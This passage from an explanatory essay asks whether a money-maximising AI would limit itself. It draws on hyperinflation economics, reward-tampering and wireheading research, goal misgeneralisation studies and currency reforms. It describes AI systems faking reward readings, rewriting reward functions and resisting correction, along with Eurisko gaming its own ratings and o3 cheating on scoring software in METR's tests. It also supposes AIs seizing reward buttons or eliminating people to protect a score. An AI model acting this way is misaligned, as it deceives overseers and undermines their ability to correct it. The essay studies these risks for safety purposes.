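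Sargent instead doubted the estimates. He showed that, if people form their expectations of inflation rationally, α can't be estimated from the data without assuming how shocks to the demand for money relate to shocks to its supply. Even with that assumption, the estimates were very imprecise. The true peaks could have been far higher than Cagan thought, so the governments may not have overshot them.

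*The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation Reconsidered* (Benati, 2023) casts doubt on whether there was a peak at all. Benati collected data on 20 hyperinflations, from the French Revolution to Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. In nearly all of them, governments that printed money faster got more real revenue, however high inflation already was. The evidence was less clear for revolutionary France, Russia and China, but even there it showed essentially no sign of a peak.

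According to Benati, so many economists believed in a peak because they used the formula e^(−απ). It produces a peak for every positive value of α, so a researcher who fits it will find one whatever the data are like. Cagan noticed that the formula fitted the last stages of some hyperinflations badly, and he left several of the final observations out of his analysis. Those observations came from Germany, Greece and post-war Hungary, the most extreme episodes he had, where the difference between formulas is easiest to see.

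A formula that fits better makes real balances proportional to π^(−γ), where γ is the percentage by which people cut their balances when inflation rises by one per cent of its current level. The printer's revenue is then proportional to

π × π^(−γ) = π^(1−γ),

which keeps rising as long as γ is less than 1. Across the 20 episodes taken together, Benati estimated γ at about one half, which makes revenue proportional to the square root of inflation. Going from 20% to 100% a month would then multiply the printer's revenue by about 2.2, whereas the example with Cagan's formula has it falling by a factor of eleven.

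Benati's account seems better supported, since it covers more episodes and keeps the extreme months that Cagan dropped. If it is correct, a purchasing-power goal restrains an AI much less than the textbook model implies. There must still be a limit, because an AI that prints money can't buy more than people have to sell. Benati thinks γ probably rises with inflation and would eventually pass 1, at which point faster printing would bring in less. But no government in the data appears to have reached that point.

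This correction leaves the basic contrast between the two goals in place, but it changes how badly an AI that wants purchasing power could treat the people it needs. In the model that Benati uses, people go to more trouble to avoid holding cash as inflation rises, and this uses up a growing part of what the economy could produce. In July 1946, prices in Hungary rose about 420 trillion-fold, doubling roughly every 15 hours. An AI that could print money and wanted real goods might have let that continue for as long as Hungarians accepted the notes.

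## Would it be satisfied by a number in an account?

An AI can't perceive purchasing power directly, so it has to work from a number in a computer. Several steps separate that number from real wealth, meaning what other people would hand over for the AI's money. The bank records the balance, the AI's software reads that record, and a program called the reward function turns the reading into a score, called a reward. Machine learning researchers often train an AI by adjusting it until its actions bring high rewards.

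The AI could interfere with any of these links. Suppose its account holds 100 tokens, bread costs 2 tokens a loaf, and it has four plans. It can trade and earn 10 more tokens. It can break into the bank's database and change its balance to a million. The bank then notices and refuses to pay out, but the false figure stays in the database. It can leave the bank alone and feed its own software a false reading. Or it can rewrite the reward function to return a million regardless of the reading.

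| Plan | Loaves it could buy | Bank's record | Reading | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 55 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Change the bank's record | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fake the reading | 50 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 50 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Trading is the only plan that gets the AI more bread. If its goal is a higher number in the bank's record, it will break into the bank. That would not be a malfunction, just as taking over a central bank would not be one for an AI that wanted units of currency. The last two plans change nothing outside the AI's own machinery. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner wired electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. The rats lost interest in food and would cross an electrified grid to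 reach the lever, as Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*.

Yampolskiy counts forgery as a human form of wireheading, because a forger gets money without supplying the goods or services it is meant to measure. A forger still needs shopkeepers to accept the notes, but an AI that fakes its own reading doesn't need anyone to accept anything. If a money-maximiser would be satisfied with a faked reading, the self-limiting argument fails.

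### Why an AI might turn down fake money

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that intelligent systems would protect themselves against counterfeit utility. He imagined a chess machine whose utility function is the total number of games it will win, and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could add to the count without winning, but it chooses actions by predicting their results, and it predicts that it would win fewer games if it spent its time doing this. So it leaves the count alone and works to stop anything else from corrupting it.

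The same reasoning applies to money. If the AI's goal is to be able to buy loaves, it predicts it could buy 50 if it fakes the reading and 55 if it trades, so it trades. The fake reward would come only after the decision, which the AI makes with its current goal.

This works only if the AI's model represents the goal correctly. Omohundro set that condition for the chess machine, which has to understand what a game is and what counts as winning. An AI that took "money" to mean a figure in a database would protect that figure just as carefully and wouldn't care about the bread.

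He also described a case in which the machine would cheat. Suppose chess machines evolved without any access to their own workings. Evolution might give them the goal of raising the count, since winning games would be the only way to raise it. If such a machine later gained access to its own memory, it would correctly conclude that it could raise the count much further by ignoring the chessboard. Training an AI on profit looks uncomfortably similar, because earning profit is usually the only way the AI can raise the profit figure during training.

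Yampolskiy has a different doubt, that no agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. He concludes that even if it were right 99% of the time, a machine making trillions of decisions a second would go astray as soon as somebody turned it on. That seems too strong, because very few of those decisions would be about changing its own goals, and it could check those repeatedly. But even an AI that got 99.99% of such decisions right would have only about a 37% chance of making 10,000 of them without a mistake.

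### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can control what they observe. It describes a hypothetical "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to change any observation before it arrives. The paper examines which kinds of ideal agent would use the box.

An agent that maximises reward would, because the reward is one of the things it observes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability, in the agent's view, that it has a working box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most

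*P* × *r* + (1 − *P*),

even on the generous assumption that the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The first is larger than the second once *P* > 1/(2 − *r*). An AI trader that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest trading will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure that it has one. A trader that expects 0.9 might hold out until it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau found that some agents that don't maximise reward would also use the box. One of their agents has a goal defined only by what it observes, so it can program the box to show the goal being reached. An AI whose goal was to *see* a balance of a million would do the same. Of the four agents they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because the box gives it no new information about the world.

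Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a self-improving AI, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was useful for its current goal. Ring and Orseau note that even this agent could use the box, because the box changes the agent's inputs and leaves its code alone.

Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's utility function over its model of the world instead of its observations. Such an agent would avoid faking its balance because it would know that the real balance hadn't changed, much as most people avoid a drug they know would distort their judgement. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard thinks an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who shoots himself because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

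Omohundro's account and Ring and Orseau's can therefore both be right, because they describe different agents. A money-maximiser would take the fake if its goal was a reward or an observation, but would turn it down if its goal concerned the world and it had a good model of it.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out more exactly what a designer would have to change. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, the last two plans in the table.

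An ordinary reward-maximiser adds up the rewards it expects to receive. If *R*ₜ is the reward function in place at time *t*, and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at that time, it maximises

Σ *R*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

If the AI rewrites the reward function, the new function assigns the later rewards. The plan to rewrite it therefore scores a million, and the AI prefers that plan to trading.

The alternative is to predict what each plan would lead to and score the results with the reward function the agent has *now*:

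Σ *R*ₙₒw(*s*ₜ).

If the AI rewrote its reward function, its account would still show 100 tokens. Its current reward function scores that outcome at 100, which is less than the 110 from trading, so the AI has no reason to make the change.

Faking the reading would still work, though, because today's reward function would score a fake reading of a million as a million. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea and apply the reward function to what the AI believes instead of to the reading. The AI knows that the bank's record still shows 100, so the fake reading scores only 100.

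An AI with both repairs would reject the last two plans but still break into the bank, because the bank's record really would show a million. It would choose trading only if the reward function also measured what the money could buy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

The repairs can also make a bad goal harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small simulated world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. The agent can also reset the rewards itself, and an ordinary reward-maximiser does so to make both objects valuable, then collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour,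 avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans with its current reward function as though it would never change has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

Suppose a designer asks an AI to maximise its account balance and later realises that the goal should have been purchasing power. An AI that judged future outcomes by its current reward function, and foresaw what the correction would do, would resist the correction for the same reason it would avoid wireheading.

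Researchers are still working out how to build agents that judge changes by their current objective. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies this principle to practical learning algorithms. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that the approach is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward function. It is harder to implement in an AI that has to learn what earns it rewards.

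### What would training on profit teach it?

Suppose an overseer rewards an AI whenever its company makes money. The AI might conclude that the overseer wants profit, or that what matters is the reward itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that no observation can refute the second conclusion.

The overseer could try to settle the matter by rewarding the AI in a month when the company lost money. This would count against the theory that profit is the goal, but the theory that reward is the goal would still fit, as it would with any pattern of rewards. An AI that took the reward theory seriously would have a reason to get control of whatever sends the rewards.

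The argument is strongest for an AI that treats its rewards as evidence about what it should maximise. Training might instead make an AI want things that usually come just before a reward, such as a signed contract or a cleared payment. That AI would need customers for longer, though contracts it signed with itself might satisfy it.

In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes considers deliberately using an AI's desire for reward to motivate it. He compares a reward button to an addictive drug. After a few presses, the AI wants more, and its owner can offer another press if the AI earns a million dollars.

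Money suits this arrangement because it is easy to check. In Byrnes's example, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, the owner waits a year before pressing the button and uses the time to look for law-breaking or other "funny business". Byrnes thinks the same method would work badly for AI safety research, because the AI would be trying to convince its overseer, and people can find wrong arguments convincing.

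Withdrawing the money is a good test of the earlier links in the chain, because a fake reading would fail at once and a false entry in the bank's database would probably be discovered within a year. As long as the AI can't reach the button, it needs a bank that pays out and customers who have money, so it has a reason to keep the economy going. But it wants the money only to get the button pressed. Byrnes accepts that, if it could, the AI would want to seize the button and wipe out humanity to stop people from turning it off. After that it would have no use for the billion dollars.

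### Have AI systems tampered with their own scores?

In a 2014 survey of wireheading, Yampolskiy gave two examples of a machine doing it, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules, and it rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating by doing nothing but finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of those that had proposed them. On other occasions, Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by shutting itself off for the night. To prevent this, Lenat kept the scoring code where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

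Later systems have done this in more sophisticated ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was meant to write a faster program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned that as its own, and disabled a step the software needed for accurate timing. On a larger set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the rates differed probably because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the first set.

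METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this kind of solution, and it answered no every time. So the cheating wasn't a misunderstanding, and better knowledge of what people mean by "profit" might not stop an AI from faking the figure. The scores in these tasks weren't monetary, and o3 worked on one task at a time. The results are evidence that a capable model will tamper with scoring software it can reach, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would want to keep a high score for ever.

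### What would it do once it had its number?

A money-maximiser that would be content with a number might seem harmless. It could set the number to the maximum and then leave everyone alone. It might even move to a small computer with a good battery and drift into deep space, where nobody would have reason to disturb it.

A number in an account could plausibly satisfy the AI if its goal is to reach that number once. If it wants to keep the number there, it has to consider what could bring it down, and people could shut the AI off, reset the number or take the computer for something else. Ring and Orseau found that, under certain conditions, an ideal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive if it has a delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations, and the world can alter its code. The agent needs to replace only the reward in its observations, so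 it can still see the rest of the world and plan against threats.

Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for every day its number stays at the maximum, and each day there is a probability *h* that somebody permanently stops this. Its expected total reward is 1/*h*, which is 1,000 if *h* is one in a thousand and 1,000,000 if *h* is one in a million. So even though the daily reward is capped, there is no limit to how much the AI can gain by reducing the risk.

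Caring less about the future helps, but perhaps not enough. If the AI values each day's reward 1% less than the day before's, the same reduction in risk raises the expected total only from about 91 to just under 100. A person might not go to much trouble for that, but this AI has no other use for its time or resources, so even a small improvement could be worth a huge effort.

An AI that decides to fake its reward wouldn't necessarily also edit its forecasts so that it always expected to survive, even though that would be easier. It would judge the edit using its current forecasts, and according to those, the edit would make it no safer.

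An AI could protect a number without killing people. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent could find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A weak AI would probably do best to avoid a fight. It might keep earning real money for a while, because its owners would investigate if profits stopped. For a much stronger AI, the safest choice might be to get rid of the people who could interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article for The Decoder that a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

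An AI whose score has no maximum has another reason to expand, because larger numbers take more memory to store. With ordinary binary numbers, each extra bit doubles the largest number the AI can record, so a single kilobyte can hold a number more than 2,400 digits long. But there is always a larger number, and every bit takes some matter to store. Yampolskiy describes the extreme case, in which a machine turns the whole universe into memory for an ever larger score. Like a paperclip maximiser, such a machine would have no use for people except as raw material.

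That depends on how the program stores numbers. A few symbols can stand for a number far too long to write out in digits, and many computers have a special code for infinity. If the reward function accepts that code, the AI can reach the highest possible score with a few bytes of memory, and would then need to protect only those bytes.

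## What becomes of the goal if its currency collapses?

If an AI had been told in 1990 to collect as many Deutsche Marks as possible, its goal would have been obsolete by 2002, when Germany had replaced the mark with the euro. It might start collecting euros, hoard old banknotes, or switch to something no government can abolish, such as gold. Only some of these choices would give it a reason to preserve human society.

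### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Researchers call a related problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. Its goal is defined in terms of some of those things, which may be missing from a better model it adopts later. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and thinks of temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it is no longer obvious how the agent should score outcomes.

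De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. The old utility function, *U*, gives a number to every state in the old model. He looks for a map, φ, that takes each state *x* in the new model to the old state it most resembles. The agent can then score *x* by translating it first:

*U*(φ(*x*)), or *U*∘φ for short.

If *x* resembles several old states, φ gives each of them a probability and the agent takes the average score.

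To find φ, de Blanc compares how the states behave and ignores their names. He also needs a map from the old model to the new one. The two maps let him translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, this gives nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The same should be true in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should match. De Blanc adds up the mismatches and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

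He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function *U* is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten searches, φ, matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle location had no counterpart, so φ split it about evenly between the old second and third. Only the right end scores 1 under *U*∘φ, so the agent still walks there, as most people would expect.

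The translation is less exact for an agent that wants as much of something as possible. Suppose the four old locations were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 under the original goal. The same map gives the five new ones values of about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, so the two middle steps are now each worth half as much as the others. The agent would still move right, but it might accept different gambles on the way. A money-maximiser whose goal was translated this way could end up with a different attitude to risk.

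De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the search isn't practical for large ones, which would include any realistic model of an economy. He doesn't say what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if its model contains quantities that vary continuously. In a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for algorithms when choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why he had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, when it gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first.

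In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a translation is sometimes certain to exist between two agents that predict the same observations using different internal concepts. One agent can be sure of recovering its concept from the other's model if the concept accounts for everything that separate parts of the observations have in common and can be worked out from any one part. Their standard example is temperature in a gas at equilibrium. Every chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one chunk from another.

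They don't discuss money, but the general price level comes fairly close to meeting these conditions while a currency works. Estimates from any large enough set of shops roughly agree. In a collapsing economy, where the official price of sugar has little to do with what anyone pays, estimates from different sets of prices vary widely. So purchasing power may be hardest to translate during a collapse, which is when the AI most needs to translate it.

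### When the currency itself disappears

In the corridor example, only the agent's model of the world changed. The same could happen with money. Suppose an AI believes its bank keeps a pile of coins for it, and then learns that its deposit is only the bank's IOU. Nothing at the bank has changed, but the AI has to work out whether its goal was ever about coins.

An AI that understood money in 2001 already knew that governments can replace currencies, so its model needed no new concepts when Germany replaced the mark. Its utility function still made sense too. If it counted marks that the AI could spend, its value fell to zero. That is bad for the AI, but it isn't an ontological crisis, so the AI doesn't need φ.

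Some critics on AI forums doubt that an agent could have an ontological crisis if its designers fix its prior and utility function at the start. The prior gives a probability to every hypothesis the agent can ever consider, and the utility function is stated in the same terms. Evidence can only make the agent shift probability from one hypothesis to another. If its prior is rich enough, the agent will describe anything new in its old vocabulary, as an AI that only had the concept of marks might think of a euro as a coin worth 1.95583 marks. If the prior isn't rich enough, the agent will become increasingly confused. Either way, it will keep applying the same utility function, although this may no longer capture what the designers meant.

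I think they are right about that type of agent, but today's AI systems learn most of their concepts in training, and nobody writes their utility functions in a fixed vocabulary. For these systems, the outcome depends on how a learned goal carries over to new circumstances.

An AI could still be dangerous after its score drops to zero. Suppose an AI that maximises German marks thinks one plan has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing back the mark and earning it a billion marks. The plan is worth 1,000 marks on average and everything else the AI could do is worth nothing, so it will put all its resources into the plan. If it had foreseen that the euro would replace the mark, it would also have had a reason to prevent the change.

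If the AI wants marks that can buy things, its plan has to include somebody who will sell things for marks. The self-limiting argument then still holds after the currency ends, although people might object to being forced to use the mark again. If the AI only counts marks, it can print them itself and doesn't need anyone to accept them.

### Three currencies that ended

Past currency reforms show how much different versions of a monetary goal can differ. One AI might count units of the old currency, another might follow the official conversion, and a third might track purchasing power.

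| Reform and holdings | Counts old units | Follows the official conversion | Tracks purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, start of 2002: 1 million marks in a bank | 0, since the account is now in euros | €511,292, which it scores as 1 million marks | Almost unchanged |
| Hungary, August 1946: 10³⁰ pengő in cash | 10³⁰ | 2.5 forints, which it scores as 10³⁰ pengő | About what one pengő bought before the inflation |
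| Zimbabwe, 2015: 350 quadrillion Zimbabwean dollars | 350 quadrillion if it keeps the notes | US$10 from a bank account, or US$1,400 for notes issued in 2008 | Whatever those US dollars will buy |

The German case is the easiest. In 1998, the Council of the European Union irrevocably fixed the rate at 1.95583 marks to the euro (*Council Regulation (EC) No 2866/98*). *Council Regulation (EC) No 974/98* (1998) required everyone to read amounts in marks in existing laws, court decisions and contracts as amounts in euros at that rate. This is close to having φ written into law. A loaf that cost 4 marks would cost about €2.05 if the baker used the official rate, so the AI could buy about as much bread as before.

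But the rule applies to "legal instruments", and a utility function probably isn't one, so the designers would have to include the conversion themselves. If they had told the AI to count marks, it would have done best to withdraw its million in banknotes before the changeover and keep them for ever, even though the issuers still had to exchange old notes for euros. If they had told it to count units of any currency, it would have had an odd preference for Italian lire, because the same wealth came to about 990 million lire.

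It may be safer for designers to refer to the institution that sets the rates than to list the rates. Bulgaria became the 21st member of the euro area on 1 January 2026, at a rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro, according to the European Central Bank's *Bulgaria introduces the euro* (2026). Germany's rate was the same, because Bulgaria had already tied the lev to the mark, one for one. The new rate required a change to the regulation of 1998, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. A goal that referred to the 1998 regulation "as amended" would therefore have covered the lev, while one that listed the original rates would not.

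Hungary shows that replacing a currency after it has failed can leave even a huge holding nearly worthless. *70 years of the forint* (Csillik, Eperjesi and colleagues, 2016) gives the rate as 400,000 quadrillion pengő to the forint, where a quadrillion is 10²⁴. One forint therefore replaced 4 × 10²⁹ pengő, and 10³⁰ pengő became 2.5 forints, roughly the real value of a single gold pengő from before the inflation. The government chose a rate that made it pointless to exchange pengő, which saved it the cost of swapping the notes.

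None of this would have lowered the score of an AI that counted pengő, and its score could have been at its highest when the money was worthless. The AI that followed the official conversion wouldn't have registered a loss on the day of the reform either. The AI that tracked purchasing power would already have lost nearly everything in the months before the reform. One Budapest family had saved 8,000 pengő before the war. In November 1944, at the controlled price, this would have bought more than 3,800 kilograms of sugar. By the end of March 1945, after the siege of the city, it would have bought about 18 kilograms.

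Even a goal of purchasing power can fail if it relies on an official price index. In January 1946 the Hungarian government introduced the tax pengő, a unit whose value was supposed to rise with retail prices. A fifth of its index consisted of industrial goods at controlled prices, whatever people actually paid. The economist István Varga found that the index was rising more slowly than other measures of prices. The tax pengő became worthless between mid-April and the end of July, and people reckoned in gold, foreign currency or ordinary goods instead. An AI that divided its money by such an index would have overestimated its purchasing power.

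Zimbabweans had used foreign currencies since 2009, but the official conversion came only in 2015, when the central bank retired the old dollar (DW, *Zimbabwe dollar decommissioned*). An AI that followed official conversions would have had no rule to follow during those six years.

When the rules did come, they set different exchange rates for bank accounts and cash. Accounts with up to 175 quadrillion Zimbabwean dollars (a quadrillion here is 10¹⁵) got a flat US$5, and larger ones got US$1 for every 35 quadrillion, according to NewsDay's *RBZ buries Zimdollar*. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *RBZ Demonetise Zim Dollar* reports that the cash rate was 250 trillion to US$1 for 2008 notes and 250 to US$1 for 2009 notes. The two cash rates are equivalent, because the 2009 notes had twelve fewer zeros. But money in 2008 notes was worth 140 times as much as the same sum in a large account, so if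 a designer had told the AI to follow "the official rate", the instruction would have been ambiguous.

The flat payment is also a problem for an AI that maximises money, because an account with one Zimbabwean dollar earned its owner as much as an account with 175 quadrillion. An AI that knew the rule in advance might have opened as many small accounts as it could. By 2015 it was too late to do this, because the bank used balances from 31 December 2008.

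In The Herald's *Zimdollar notes exchange date set* (2015), Mangudya says that the exchange was meant to remove the currency's legal status, not to compensate people for the hyperinflation. The AI that tracked purchasing power might have done better by selling its notes to collectors. In 2011 the 100-trillion-dollar note could fetch 15 times its official value on eBay, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At long last, Zimbabwe says goodbye to its hyperinflated currency*.

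### What could take the currency's place?

Designers who want to decide in advance what their AI should do if the dollar fails have several options.

| What the AI wants after the collapse | Could the designers settle it in advance? | Would it need other people? |
|---|---|---|
| The currency that replaces the old one | Partly, if an official conversion exists and the AI can't influence it | Yes, if it wants purchasing power and only people sell things |
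| Gold or energy | Yes, in grams or joules | Only to help it get them |
| Matter and computing power | Mostly, though "computing power" needs a careful definition | Only to help it get them |
| Its last balance in the old currency | Yes, by storing the number | No |
| Nothing in particular | In theory, by giving every outcome the same score | No |

The options that are easiest to write down also give the AI the least reason to keep people. A gram of gold is easy to define, but "whatever money people use next" would be hard to define in advance, because designers would have to say who counts as using it and what happens if half the country uses US dollars and the other half uses cigarettes.

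If the AI's balance were frozen when the currency collapsed, the AI would have a strong reason to get it as high as possible beforehand, and could do that by printing money until the currency failed. It would have nothing left to gain after the collapse, but it might still guard the stored number if it could imagine any way of losing it.

An AI left with no preferences after the collapse might still be unsafe, because it might not stop acting. Programs it had set up earlier to protect its computers or improve its own code could keep running, and it would have no reason to turn them off. It would also have to give every outcome it considers exactly the same score to have no preferences. Otherwise, even a tiny chance that some old currency might return could decide everything it does.

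A fallback goal can also change how the AI behaves while the currency still works. Suppose its utility function counts the loaves of bread its dollars can buy, but switches to counting tonnes of steel if the dollar fails. If its dollars can buy a million loaves and it thinks it could get two million tonnes of steel after a collapse, it has an incentive to wreck the dollar, because that would double its score. Similarly, a homeowner has an incentive to burn down a house that is insured for more than it is worth.

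The designers could limit the fallback score to slightly less than the AI's score before the collapse. The AI would then usually score higher by preserving the dollar, along with the people who use it if the dollar depends on them. For this to work, the designers must define "collapse" so that the AI can't meet the definition without a real one, and measure the AI's earlier score in a way it can't inflate.

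### What would training leave it wanting?

All these options assume that someone writes the utility function by hand. A developer who trains an AI can only reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. While the dollar holds its value, almost anything that earns dollars also earns purchasing power and control over resources, so an AI that wanted any one of the three could behave in much the same way throughout its training.

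*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind about honesty. In its setting, an AI answers questions about things its developers can't observe, such as whether the sun was shining when they only have readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers want the AI to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are always correct during training, both kinds of AI get the same feedback. The paper shows that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI.

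The theorem isn't about money, but the difficulty is similar. Developers could reduce it by including simulated currency collapses in training, which would at least distinguish between the goals they had thought of. They might also be able to examine the AI's internal workings, since the theorem only covers methods that rely on its behaviour.

Experiments suggest that AIs often learn a different goal from the one their developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place. An AI trained to increase a dollar balance might similarly keep adding to that particular account after the money in it had become worthless.

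An AI can also keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which agents trained with twice as many chests as keys collected every key in a setting where they could use only half of them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found something similar in a language model that had to reach a goal on a grid. When the researchers removed a locked door but left its key, the key still influenced where the model went. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a little like Mill's account of how people come to love money. An AI that had learned to earn dollars to buy things might keep collecting dollars even when nobody would sell it anything.

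Retraining the AI on a new currency might not erase the old goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve had one target, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with a target that could be different. The agents then chose between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes they had never seen. Their choices were consistent enough that a model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

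The agents usually cared more about shape than colour, and what they had learned to value in the first stage still affected their choices after the second. When the targets in both stages shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about what was new. Suppose a company trained an AI to maximise dollars and then retrained it on a new currency. Both involve making a number in an account go up. If the same pattern held, retraining would strengthen the AI's attachment to that number, and the AI would learn less about what makes the new currency worth having. Results from small agents in mazes are weak evidence about a capable AI, but they give a reason to doubt that its goal would simply move to the next currency.

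### From money to matter

The change that matters most for people is a switch from money to real resources. Hungarians also turned from the pengő to gold in 1946, but they valued gold largely for what others would give them for it. An AI could do the same. If it valued its gold by how much bread the gold could buy, gold would be its new money, and it would still need someone to sell it bread.

An AI that measured its wealth in grams of gold would value the gold just as much in a world without people. The 2008 proposal to measure wealth in gold or oil had this problem. Like a paperclip maximiser, the AI would trade with people only until it could run the mines more cheaply itself. The same problem arises if the AI measures its wealth in energy or computing power, and people would also be using electricity and land that it could use for its own purposes.

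An AI that had always valued resources, and money only as a way of getting them, could make the switch while the dollar was still sound, as soon as taking something became easier than buying it.

An AI could keep wanting purchasing power but stop wanting to trade with people. De Blanc's map matches the parts of two models by how they behave, whatever their names are. Applied to money, it would match a million marks with €511,292 because both can buy the same things, as the designers would want. For the same reason, it could match a shop run by people with a shop run by software, if both supplied bread.

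## Does money need humans, or only someone who accepts it?

An AI that could buy bread as easily from software as from people could lose all its human trading partners and stay rich. The self-limiting argument therefore depends on people being the only ones who can keep money valuable. Two currencies kept circulating for years after losing their states in the 1990s, although many economists have made a similar argument about governments, that paper money keeps its value only with a state behind it.

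### The Somali shilling

When President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, rival militias fought over Somalia and looters wrecked its central bank. Shilling notes had never carried a promise of redemption, and now no government took them for taxes or made creditors accept them. Luther and White show in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears* that people kept using them anyway. On 31 March 1992 a dollar bought 3,800 shillings, and the rate changed daily.

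Regional governments in Somaliland and Puntland may have given the shilling some support at times. Luther and White therefore count only two periods as clearly stateless, from January to May 1991 and from January 1995 to August 1998.

They explain the shilling's survival by habit. A trader accepted it today because others had accepted it yesterday, and knew that everyone else was reasoning the same way. They use a well-known model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright, in which traders meet in pairs at random and decide whether to take a token that nobody can consume. In a simplified version, a trader gives up goods worth 4 to get a token, and can later spend it on goods worth 10 if the next trader accepts it. If *p* is the probability of that, taking the token makes sense when

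10*p* > 4,

or when *p* is above 40%. If everybody expects acceptance, everybody accepts, and if everybody expects refusal, everybody refuses.

A new token has no history, so *p* may start near zero. A government can raise it by having its own offices and employees take the token. If they make up more than 40% of traders, everyone else has a reason to take it too. After thirty years of use, people expect others to accept the token anyway, so the government's share can fall to zero without pushing *p* below the threshold. Luther and White conclude that the state was probably necessary to launch the shilling but not to keep it in use.

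With no central bank in Somalia, anyone who could hire a printer could issue shillings. The warlord Mohamed Farah Aideed ordered about 165 billion of them from a Canadian firm in 1996. The largest note, for 1,000 shillings, fell from 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, but *The monetary mechanism of stateless Somalia* (Luther, 2015) finds that its value eventually settled at the cost of producing another one. Forgers could have kept making a profit by printing larger denominations, but *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia* (Mubarak, 2002) reports that they didn't dare, in case the public refused the notes.

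So the cost of printing and shipping paper limited the money supply, which is part of a central bank's job. A digital currency would need some other limit, because copying a number costs almost nothing.

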